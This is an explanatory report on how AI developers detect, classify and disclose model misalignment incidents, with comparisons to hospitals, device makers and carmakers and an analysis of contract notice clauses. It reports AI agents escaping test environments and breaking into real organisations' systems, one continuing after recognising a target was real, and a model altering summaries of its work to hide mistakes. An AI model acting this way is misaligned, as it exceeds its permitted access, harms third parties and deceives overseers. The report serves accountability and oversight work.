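OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the company's models take against their instructions or safety limits. Researchers report cases to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches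 framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complex cases take longer to understand, but they are also the most likely to affect outsiders, who have the most to gain from an early warning.

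Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's act and the EU's code, staff assess whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, investigate it, and then analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide that one does, they prepare the report within the legal deadline. The published framework sets no time limit for deciding this, although OpenAI's internal response plan may.

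An outsider with access to the records can detect this kind of delay by comparing the date staff first recorded an event with the date somebody classified it. An entry that stays "under review" for weeks, with no date for a decision, is worth asking about.

### Waiting for certainty

A provider can also classify an event promptly but say nothing until it is sure of every detail. OpenAI did something close to this in Australia.

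On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to reach non-public data at one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The agency later confirmed that the weakness in its server was still there, so anyone else who found it in those 29 days could have used it.

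OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He said it had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

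Nine days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described a stricter test for contacting affected organisations to journalists in Singapore. He said OpenAI does so immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something" (*OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, The Straits Times). He admitted that the company should have been much faster in Australia but did not commit to a deadline. This test is hard to reconcile with Kwon's "partial information", and only OpenAI can say when it became confident.

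Lehane's defence was that some governments want a deep analysis, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does. A provider can satisfy both by sending a short warning at once and the analysis later. In the illustrative case, even if nine of every ten warnings were false alarms, handling all ten would cost the deployer $20,000, and the genuine one would prevent $2.25 million of its loss. A warning costs more if the recipient reacts drastically, as Services Australia did by taking its portal offline, but the recipient can decide for itself whether to do that.

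A finding may be going unreported if staff have drafted a notice but not sent it, or if they must find the root cause before anyone writes to the customer.

### Not looking, or not logging

A provider may miss an event because it has no logs, deletes them early, or keeps them and does not read them.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, the earliest case dating from April. Anthropic had begun to look only after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, when staff saw suspicious transcripts, identified all three incidents the next day and sent notices on 27 July. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for up to three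 months before a search of a few days found it.

*Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions, and that Anthropic conceded it could have done more to review its logs and transcripts. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to an "operational failure". It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had left them connected. This explains the break-ins, but not why nobody noticed them for months. Once Anthropic knew, it took three days to notify the victims it could reach, while OpenAI took 29 days to notify Medicare.

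Searching for past incidents can be expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour, with AI models doing much of the reading, according to Information Age. The provider must then classify and perhaps disclose what it finds, so a provider that cares only about cost has two reasons not to search. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, suspects that several leading companies have had incidents that they missed or kept quiet, according to ARY News' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026).

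A provider that reports no incidents should be able to say how many sessions it reviewed and how. If a provider finds incidents only after a rival's announcement or a journalist's call, its routine monitoring is probably weak.

### Calling it a security matter, a bug or a research result

Most large companies have separate procedures for security incidents, software faults and research findings, so the label staff first give an event affects who hears about it and when. A security team may write privately to the owner of the damaged system, engineers may fix a bug in the next release, and researchers may save a result for a paper.

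When OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it, Reuters found. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the episode differed from the Hugging Face breach, which had security consequences for another company. But it rejects OpenAI's claim that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, because OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice. That criticism is only partly fair, because the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and taking over an abandoned website would not clearly be one.

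The line between a security incident and a safety incident is unstable. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI first viewed the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models "resorting to misaligned strategies" had driven it. Hugging Face had a break-in to repair, but the breach was also evidence of how the models might behave for any other customer.

Treating a finding as research can delay its disclosure for months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, or had added them to the system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. One of the six cases it published in September was from October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite it as a source. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its own work during training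 to cover up mistakes. A bureau that relied on the released version to summarise payroll corrections would have wanted to know about this as soon as OpenAI did.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during tests that Irregular ran. It guessed passwords until it got into one, and it got into the other two with login details it had found in public repositories. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the incidents did not warrant publication because they had caused no harm. It also said they were not misalignment because the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports both statements. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay researchers to find weaknesses, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during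 cybersecurity test*. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look for weaknesses, and these three had not.

Three years earlier, OpenAI had relied on the same kind of reason as Google's "no harm," though the case involved a human hacker rather than a finding about a model. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff forum. Executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

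A label is suspicious if the people who choose it benefit from the slower procedure, or if it changes after someone outside the company asks.

### Splitting linked events

If a duty to disclose applies only to incidents above a certain size, a provider can avoid it by recording a larger problem as several smaller incidents. Suppose a contract requires notice of any incident that exposes more than 1,000 employees' records, and a payroll model makes 17 stray copies, each with the records of 900 different employees. The provider would have to report the copies if it recorded them as one fault affecting 15,300 employees, but not if it recorded them as 17 incidents.

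Splitting can happen innocently, because monitoring software opens a new ticket for each event and a different engineer may close each one. Companies also count incidents differently. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents and traced all of them to one mistake in the test environment, so a reader could see the connection. OpenAI's agents entered several Australian government websites, and Services Australia rated the breach of a Medicare statistics portal as low in impact. That rating was defensible for the portal alone, but a government would reasonably be more worried by one developer's agents entering several of its sites. There is no public evidence that OpenAI separated the events to make them look smaller.

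Sometimes no single developer can see the whole pattern. Irregular's test environments were involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and each developer could honestly describe its own cases as a few isolated accidents. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson said the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incidents and those at other developers, and that Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

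Sorting a provider's minor incidents by cause instead of by date can reveal whether one problem has been split into several reports. Many small tickets with the same root cause and separate severity scores suggest that nobody has assessed their combined severity.

### Relying on an evaluation exclusion

A law or contract that excludes evaluations makes it easier for a provider to treat everything that starts in a test as exempt, including what happens after a model leaves the test. Google and OpenAI did not rely on a legal exclusion to explain their silence, but all the break-ins discussed here began in testing or training.

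OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not cover all the risks the company faces. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

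Excluding tests has some justification, because developers often create conditions that no customer would face. Anthropic had removed its usual safeguards and told Claude that it was in a simulation. Neither condition would normally apply to a customer's copy of Claude, so a break-in under those conditions is weak evidence about an ordinary deployment.

Some of the behaviour could also occur outside the test, though. According to Hamit, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that one of its targets was probably real but did not stop, and sometimes concluded that the real company was part of the test. A payroll bureau's instructions can also be wrong or out of date, and its managers would want to know whether the model stops when the evidence contradicts those instructions. The provider should therefore ask whether the unsafe behaviour depended on the test conditions.

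A contract that defines "incident" as only events "in production" or in the customer's own use is a warning sign. So is evidence in a provider's records that a test environment had a route to the internet.

### Reporting little, late or to the wrong address

A provider can send a notice and still leave the recipient uninformed. OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Services Australia's mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's team informed the prime minister's office on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said his government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government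 health portal* (2026).

The email said that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described an intrusion by OpenAI's own agent as a "security vulnerability", which made it resemble the reports such a mailbox receives from well-meaning outsiders.

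OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) may explain why OpenAI wrote to the address it did. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. Staff validate each finding, a security engineer reviews it, and OpenAI prefers to send it privately to the owner's security mailbox. That is sensible when OpenAI has only noticed a weakness, but less so when its agent has already used the weakness to get inside. A telephone call might have alerted Services Australia a few days sooner, but the delay before OpenAI wrote was much longer, at 29 days.

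OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September and more than 100 by the October hearing. It notifies organisations when its models may have bypassed their security controls or impaired an online service, or when misaligned behaviour has harmed their website. These criteria would not require it to warn a website whose defences had held, or a business, such as the payroll bureau, that uses the same models but was not itself a target.

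An adequate notice goes to a named person who must acknowledge it, gives the dates of the event and its discovery, and states plainly that the provider's own model was responsible.

### Redaction and legal privilege

A provider can publicly disclose an incident and still omit the details customers need to act. Google said only that the version of Gemini involved was not the latest, so a company using an older version could not tell whether it was running the same model. Anthropic withheld the victims' names but named two of the three models, which was more useful to its customers.

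Withholding victims' names is often reasonable. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, and they may prefer silence. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. A victim's wish for privacy does not justify hiding which model was involved or what it did.

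Legal privilege can shield the documents that would show what a provider knew. In the United States, it protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. If the provider's lawyers commission the investigation, the provider can argue that both rules cover the report. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts, so a customer can still ask what the model did and when staff first knew. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia also ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

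Lawyers can also influence whether an investigation starts. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation into the German wiki. The usual sign that legal privilege is overused is that lawyers have marked even engineers' routine notes as privileged and no separate factual timeline exists.

### Concealment and honest misjudgement

The cases above show different kinds of failure. In the 2023 and wiki cases, OpenAI knew what had happened and chose not to publish it, as did Google in the Gemini case. No public evidence shows that anyone at either company withheld information they believed a law or contract required them to disclose. Anthropic could not have disclosed its April incident before July because it did not know about it, so the fair criticism concerns its monitoring. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew and intended to tell the victim but,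 by its own account, took too long.

A company's reasons for not publishing an incident are more convincing if it wrote them down before anyone asked. Google learned of its incidents in late July, according to Gulf News, and gave its reasons publicly in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked. A dated note from July explaining why the three intrusions did not warrant publication would be better evidence of good faith than a statement to a reporter. Google may have such a note, and it did inform the three companies and federal authorities.

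OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including one at RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported them. That could reflect concealment, a high threshold applied sincerely, or staff too busy with Hugging Face to handle other incidents. A longer record would help distinguish these explanations, because honest errors should sometimes produce unnecessary reports as well as missing ones. If a provider's mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six in a row all being failures to report would be 1 in 64. An auditor who found that pattern would have good reason to examine how the company decides what to report, even if every employee involved had been sincere.

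## What other industries show when the reporting firm decides

In older industries where firms, like AI companies, classify their own events, researchers have estimated what share of reportable events firms leave out. They compare firms' reports with a second record, such as patients' medical charts or a company's share price. The AI incidents of 2026 don't support a similar estimate for AI companies because they came to light one at a time.

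### Hospitals and the harm in their own charts

American hospitals run internal systems in which staff log harm to patients, and the hospital decides what counts as harm. To check these systems, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the charts of 770 Medicare patients, a nationally representative sample of those discharged in October 2018. It found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient and asked the hospitals about each one. According to Advisory Board (2025), 154 hospitals answered for 266 of the events in 2023. Their systems had captured 94 of those 266, or 35%, and had missed 49%. It was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%.

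HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. According to the report, as quoted by TechTarget, they saw such events as "part of the normal course of patient care", like known complications and side effects. In another 20% of cases, staff could not tell the harm from the patient's illness. Staff conceded in only 8% of cases that the system should have caught the event. The report attributes the misses mostly to narrow definitions, so many hospitals were following their own rules when they missed the harm.

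The study has limits. The hospitals answered about five years after the events, and all the patients were on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The reviewers also had to judge what counted as harm. The hospitals did better than in a study published in 2012, in which they missed 86% of harm events.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that, of the 94 harm events hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They had reported five. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths, one of them after a five-day delay in surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported. But if hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other harm (35%) and report a third of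 those, about 12% reach the authorities. The true figure may be higher, since staff probably notice the worst events more often.

### Listed companies and cyberattacks

Few listed companies have filed under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC's rule on material cybersecurity incidents. Eleven did so in roughly the first 100 days after the rule took effect in December 2023, according to the law firm Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024). *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports a total of 26 by 11 February 2025. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a blog, cites a May 2026 Debevoise count of 29. If the two totals use the same method, only three more companies reported a material incident in those 15 months.

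SEC staff guidance explains some of the decline. In the first months, companies used Item 1.05 even for incidents they considered immaterial or had not finished assessing. In May 2024 SEC staff asked them to keep it for material incidents and to report others voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading with no deadline. Debevoise (2025) counted 17 companies using Item 1.05 in the five months before the staff's statement and nine in the seven months after it. By May 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, 50 companies had filed under Item 8.01, and only five of them had also filed under Item 1.05.

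An early voluntary filing helps investors and protects the company from the charge that it hid something. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data company sec-api.io, gives the example of Upbound Group, which in 2026 disclosed incidents under Item 8.01, called them "not material" on the facts it had, and promised to reassess. Most of the 50 companies may have been right that their incidents were minor, but the counts don't show whether they were, because nobody knows how many material incidents occurred. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the growth in ransomware would suggest, and little detail in them. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found more detail in later filings, particularly under Item 1.05.

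*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered. If the fall in price measures how serious an attack was, companies disclosed the minor attacks and withheld the serious ones, the reverse of what a materiality threshold should produce.

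Other explanations are possible. Serious attacks are easier for outsiders to discover, so the withheld attacks in the sample may be worse than the ones that stayed secret. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. And the data come from before Item 1.05, when the duty to disclose was weaker. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that insiders traded significantly in their companies' shares while an attack was still secret. Insiders did this less where state law clearly required the company to report, and more where managers had discretion.

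### Late reports and wrong labels for medical devices

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so the rule covers near misses. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event. Researchers led by Alexander Everhart at Washington University in St. Louis measured how often manufacturers met it. They compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report, for all of the roughly 4.4 million initial reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

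| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* shows that about 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, including 1,004 about deaths. Its opening claim of more than 1.2 million late reports is too strong because it includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones.

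Three manufacturers, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, sent 54.8% of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the late reports. Its maker filed other reports on time throughout the period but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The timing looks bad, but the researchers could not establish motives, and they note that manufacturers may need time to verify events.

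The study probably understates the problem, because it omits events that manufacturers never reported, and a company that misstates when it learned of an event will appear to have reported on time. The study could measure lateness only because the FDA's deadline runs from when the company learns of the event. If the deadline had run from the company's own determination, as under Item 1.05, companies that were slow to decide would have counted as on time.

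Manufacturers and others who file these reports also classify each one as a death, injury, malfunction or other. The FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report in the other categories. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" and reviewed a sample of 1,000 reports not filed as deaths. It estimated that 17% of the deaths, about 31,500, were in the wrong category. A few of those reports may have been classified correctly, since a patient can die of a cause clearly unrelated to the device.

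Manufacturers also sometimes overstate how serious an event was. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model relabel 1,841 reports about AI-based devices without seeing the manufacturers' labels. It disagreed with the manufacturer about the type of event in 119 cases, six of which involved deaths. Four human reviewers unanimously agreed with the model that one "injury" was a death. The patient, who had suffered a stroke, stopped breathing during a scan, and the camera's position had kept staff from seeing her distress. The reviewers also unanimously agreed that three reported "deaths" were only malfunctions. The evidence is thin, with so few reviewers and deaths, but the errors don't look like a uniform effort to play events down.

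### General Motors and the "customer convenience" label

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and the power assistance for steering and brakes. GM's engineers knew of such stalls by the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. Because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort, they classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience. They had not realised that turning the switch also disabled the airbags.

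American carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. As long as GM treated the faulty switch as an inconvenience, it did not make that determination. The law requires a recall for a safety defect, but classifying the fault as an inconvenience let managers consider whether a better switch was worth its price, and they decided it was not. In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers remove heavy items from their key rings.

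In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch but kept the old part number. When investigators later tried to find out why airbags failed to open in crashes of older cars but not newer ones, they had no record that the switch had changed. GM began the recall only in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated the delay for GM, reported in 2014 that people had failed to share information or take responsibility, but he found no evidence of a deliberate company-wide cover-up. His firm had worked for GM before, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. The regulator, NHTSA, did little better. It had data on crashes in which the airbags failed, but decided against a formal investigation in 2007.

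The GM case shows how a company can keep its first label for a fault after new facts undermine it. GM's engineers classed the fault as an inconvenience based on the stall alone, and nobody had to reconsider when reports of fatal crashes arrived. One case cannot show how often such labels are wrong, and GM must have correctly classed many other faults as inconveniences. A rule that made any loss of engine power in a moving car reportable would have required GM to report this fault to NHTSA in 2005, along with a great many stalls from other causes.

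### Whether fixed criteria capture more

In 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order that requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed result, such as a death, an opened airbag or a person taken to hospital. For vehicles that drive themselves, the list also includes minor damage. A company does not have to decide whether the automation was at fault or whether the crash was important.

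The order created a new national record of crashes, but the data were noisy. Many of the early reports on self-driving vehicles described minor collisions without injuries, and more than one company may report the same crash. A carmaker whose cars send back data automatically learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it can report a higher total even if its cars are no more dangerous. In 2025 NHTSA was able to raise the threshold for reporting minor crashes to $1,000 of property damage because the old threshold was checkable. It also gave companies more time to report serious crashes.

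A fixed reporting trigger does not ensure that a company's report is complete. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. The omission was relatively easy to prove because Cruise had filed a report that could be compared with video.

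Hospitals must report certain infections to a national system under criteria set by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they reported only four of the nine captured events in the inspector general's sample that met these criteria. In one case, staff believed a patient had arrived with an intestinal infection, but HHS OIG's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals reported only one of eight events covered by state rules, but the samples are too small to compare, and many state rules also use fixed lists.

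Deciding whether to report a fall in a nursing home takes even less judgement. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital. So a clear trigger does not guarantee a report, but its main advantage is that an outsider with the records can establish that a report is missing. Records can show whether an infection was present on admission, whereas a reviewer who thinks that an event was "material" has only a competing opinion.

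No study here applied both fixed criteria and a firm's own judgement to the same events, so it is unknown how many more events, if any, fixed criteria would capture.

### What over-reporting costs

The near-miss rule for medical devices sets a low threshold for reporting, but it has moved the firm's discretion to a later step instead of removing it. Malfunctions made up 65% of the 4.4 million reports in Everhart's study. The FDA received about 3,600 reports a day, and at ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 75 people eight hours a day, every day of the year. Only about 11 reports a day were labelled as deaths, which helps explain why the agency concentrates on those. But the reporting company often chooses the label, so its judgement affects which reports the agency reads.

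A large number of reports can also make a company look more dangerous than it is. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-based devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The team declined to call those devices unsafe, because the database does not show how often people use each device, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Customers who treat a high count as a bad sign give companies a reason to report less.

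Many of the reports lacked too much information to be useful. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Both reported deaths involved users of the same glucose monitor, and neither report gave a reason to blame the device. Sorting out such reports takes time a regulator could spend on real failures. A rule that required fewer fields and enforced them would probably lose little useful information.

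### What carries over to AI providers

The hospital staff left harm unrecorded mainly because they had stopped thinking of frequent complications as harm. In the same way, an engineer who sees models exceed their permissions every week may stop thinking of it as a safety finding. The problem could be worse in AI, because medicine has long experience of deciding what counts as an injury, while AI companies have no agreed definition of an incident.

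AI providers can detect some incidents more easily than device makers can. A device maker usually depends on patients and doctors to tell it what went wrong. Babic and colleagues cite a report in which the maker of the glucose monitor could not investigate because the user refused to help. An AI provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep a detailed record of each session, subject to its privacy commitments, and search it with software. It therefore has less excuse for missing events than a device maker. The provider knows less when a deployer runs the model on its own machines, or when the important consequence appears only in the deployer's files.

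HHS OIG could measure what hospitals missed because it could read patients' charts. A deployer normally can't read equivalent records to check an AI provider, and a private company has no public share price to examine. The percentages in this section therefore should not be applied to AI companies. A provider might miss 5% of its serious findings or 80%, and no published study gives the rate.

The FDA's test for malfunctions would not have protected the payroll bureau. The test is whether the fault would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. A stray copy of a file would almost never injure anyone, and even if the test covered financial loss, a 2% chance that one of the copies reaches an outsider is far from "likely". A deployer that uses the test for AI near misses would have to add loss of data and money, and set a lower probability.

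AI faults also depend on where the model is used. A pump that delivers the wrong dose is broken in every hospital, whereas a model can work well for one group of people and badly for another without any part of it failing. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's concept of a malfunction doesn't cover this well. A payroll model that handles monthly salaries correctly but misreads irregular shifts might never prompt a malfunction report. For that kind of fault, the customer needs the provider to say which tasks and data it tested the model on, because only the customer knows whether its own work resembles them.

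Customers of AI providers are in a stronger position than patients, who cannot negotiate with the maker of an insulin pump about its reports to the FDA. A payroll bureau can at least ask its AI provider for notice of the events it cares about, and can switch off the model when it gets one. It should also ask about that provider's own reporting habits, since an industry average can hide large differences between companies. Three of 3,028 device makers were responsible for more than half the late reports. With only a dozen or so providers of the most capable models, one careless company could matter just as much.

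## Reading a provider's contract for a duty to disclose

In their standard contracts, AI providers promise to notify customers of security breaches that expose the customers' data, but rarely of findings about how a model behaves. A deployer can check its contract for which events trigger a notice, who judges whether one has happened, how soon the notice is due, what it must contain, and what the provider risks by not sending it.

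### Finding the documents that apply

The deployer first needs to know which company its contract is with. If the payroll bureau uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, its contract is with Microsoft. If it bought payroll software that runs on Anthropic's Claude, any promises Anthropic made were to the software vendor, and the bureau has only the vendor's promises. OpenAI's business agreement expressly gives third parties no rights.

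A provider's terms are also spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists separate documents, including a services agreement, service terms and a data processing addendum. The promise to notify customers of a breach is in the addendum, which covers the handling of personal data. The main agreement incorporates the addendum through a single cross-reference, so a manager who read only the main agreement would find no duty to notify.

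OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced by one dated 1 January 2026, gives priority to the order form if the documents conflict, then to the service terms, then to the agreement itself. A customer that negotiates a duty to disclose safety findings should therefore put it in the order form. Putting it in a purchase order would have no effect, because the agreement makes the customer's purchase-order terms void. The 2026 passages on termination and excluded damages quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms, match the older text, but a customer should check the version it accepted.

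A provider's public commitments are usually not part of its contract. The 2025 agreement incorporates three sets of OpenAI policies, covering particular services, publication and acceptable use. OpenAI's September 2026 framework for reporting misaligned behaviour is not one of them, so a customer could not sue for breach of contract merely because OpenAI missed the framework's six-day target.

### What four providers promise

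The table lists the standard promises of four large providers. The entries for Google and Microsoft are based on the data processing addenda the two companies published in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "Personal Data Breach" | "Security Breach" affecting personal data | Breach of Google's security affecting customer data | Breach of security affecting customer or personal data |
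| Who judges first | OpenAI, by becoming aware | Anthropic, by becoming aware | Google, by becoming aware | Microsoft, by becoming aware |
| Deadline | "without undue delay" | 48 hours at most | Promptly and without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay |
| Content | None listed | Nature of the breach, likely consequences and countermeasures | Nature of the breach, countermeasures, advice to the customer and a contact | Detailed information, not itemised |
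| If the provider fails to notify | Ordinary contract claim, capped | Ordinary contract claim, capped | Depends on the main agreement | Depends on the main agreement |

None of the four limits its duty to material breaches. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) promises notice of "any" personal data breach, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) uses the same word. The bureau would therefore gain nothing by negotiating a better definition of "material" here. The duty is limited instead by the kind of event the clause covers.

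The four clauses are similar because lawyers wrote them to comply with European data-protection law, which requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to report any breach to that customer without undue delay. They work well for that purpose. If Anthropic's security team learns that an outsider has copied the bureau's data, Anthropic must tell the bureau within 48 hours. OpenAI's clause sets no fixed deadline, so an arbitrator would have to decide how much delay was undue. A delay like the 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia would be hard to defend.

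OpenAI's addendum does not list what a notice must contain, though it commits OpenAI to "reasonable assistance" with the customer's own legal duties. For personal data covered by United Kingdom law, however, the addendum incorporates the European Union's standard clauses on international transfers, which require a notice to include a contact point, a description of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken. A customer elsewhere could ask for the same list, and OpenAI could hardly call it unworkable, having already accepted it for data covered by UK law.

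Some products have weaker terms. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, each party must report a security incident only if it is "reasonably likely to affect the other Party's rights or obligations" under data-protection law. The company that suffered the breach therefore has to estimate how it affects the other party's legal position, which the company usually knows little about.

### What "security breach" leaves out

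OpenAI defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data that OpenAI or its contractors are processing for the customer (the full list of outcomes is slightly longer). Anthropic's definition is similar but requires a breach of "Anthropic's security". Here is how the two definitions would treat seven events.

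| Event | Would the provider have to notify the bureau? |
|---|---|
| An outsider copies the bureau's payroll sessions from the provider's servers | Yes |
| An outsider copies the bureau's price list, which names no individuals, from the same servers | No, because the list contains no personal data |
| Testers find that the model copies files into forbidden folders in 3 of 2,000 sessions | No |
| The model makes such a copy on the bureau's own system | Arguable against OpenAI, unlikely against Anthropic |
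| A filter that blocks malicious instructions hidden in documents fails for a week | Only if personal data were exposed as a result |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Only if customers' personal data went too |
| An agent escapes from a test and reads staff files on the bureau's own server | Probably not, because the provider was not processing those files for the bureau |

The copy on the bureau's own system is the closest case. Anthropic could answer that its own security held and that the fault appeared on the customer's machines. OpenAI's definition does not specify whose security must fail, and the model had processed the payroll file. OpenAI would reply that the file never left the bureau, so nobody lost it or saw it without permission. The bureau's argument would be much stronger if the copy had reached an outsider, but notice would then come too late to prevent the leak.

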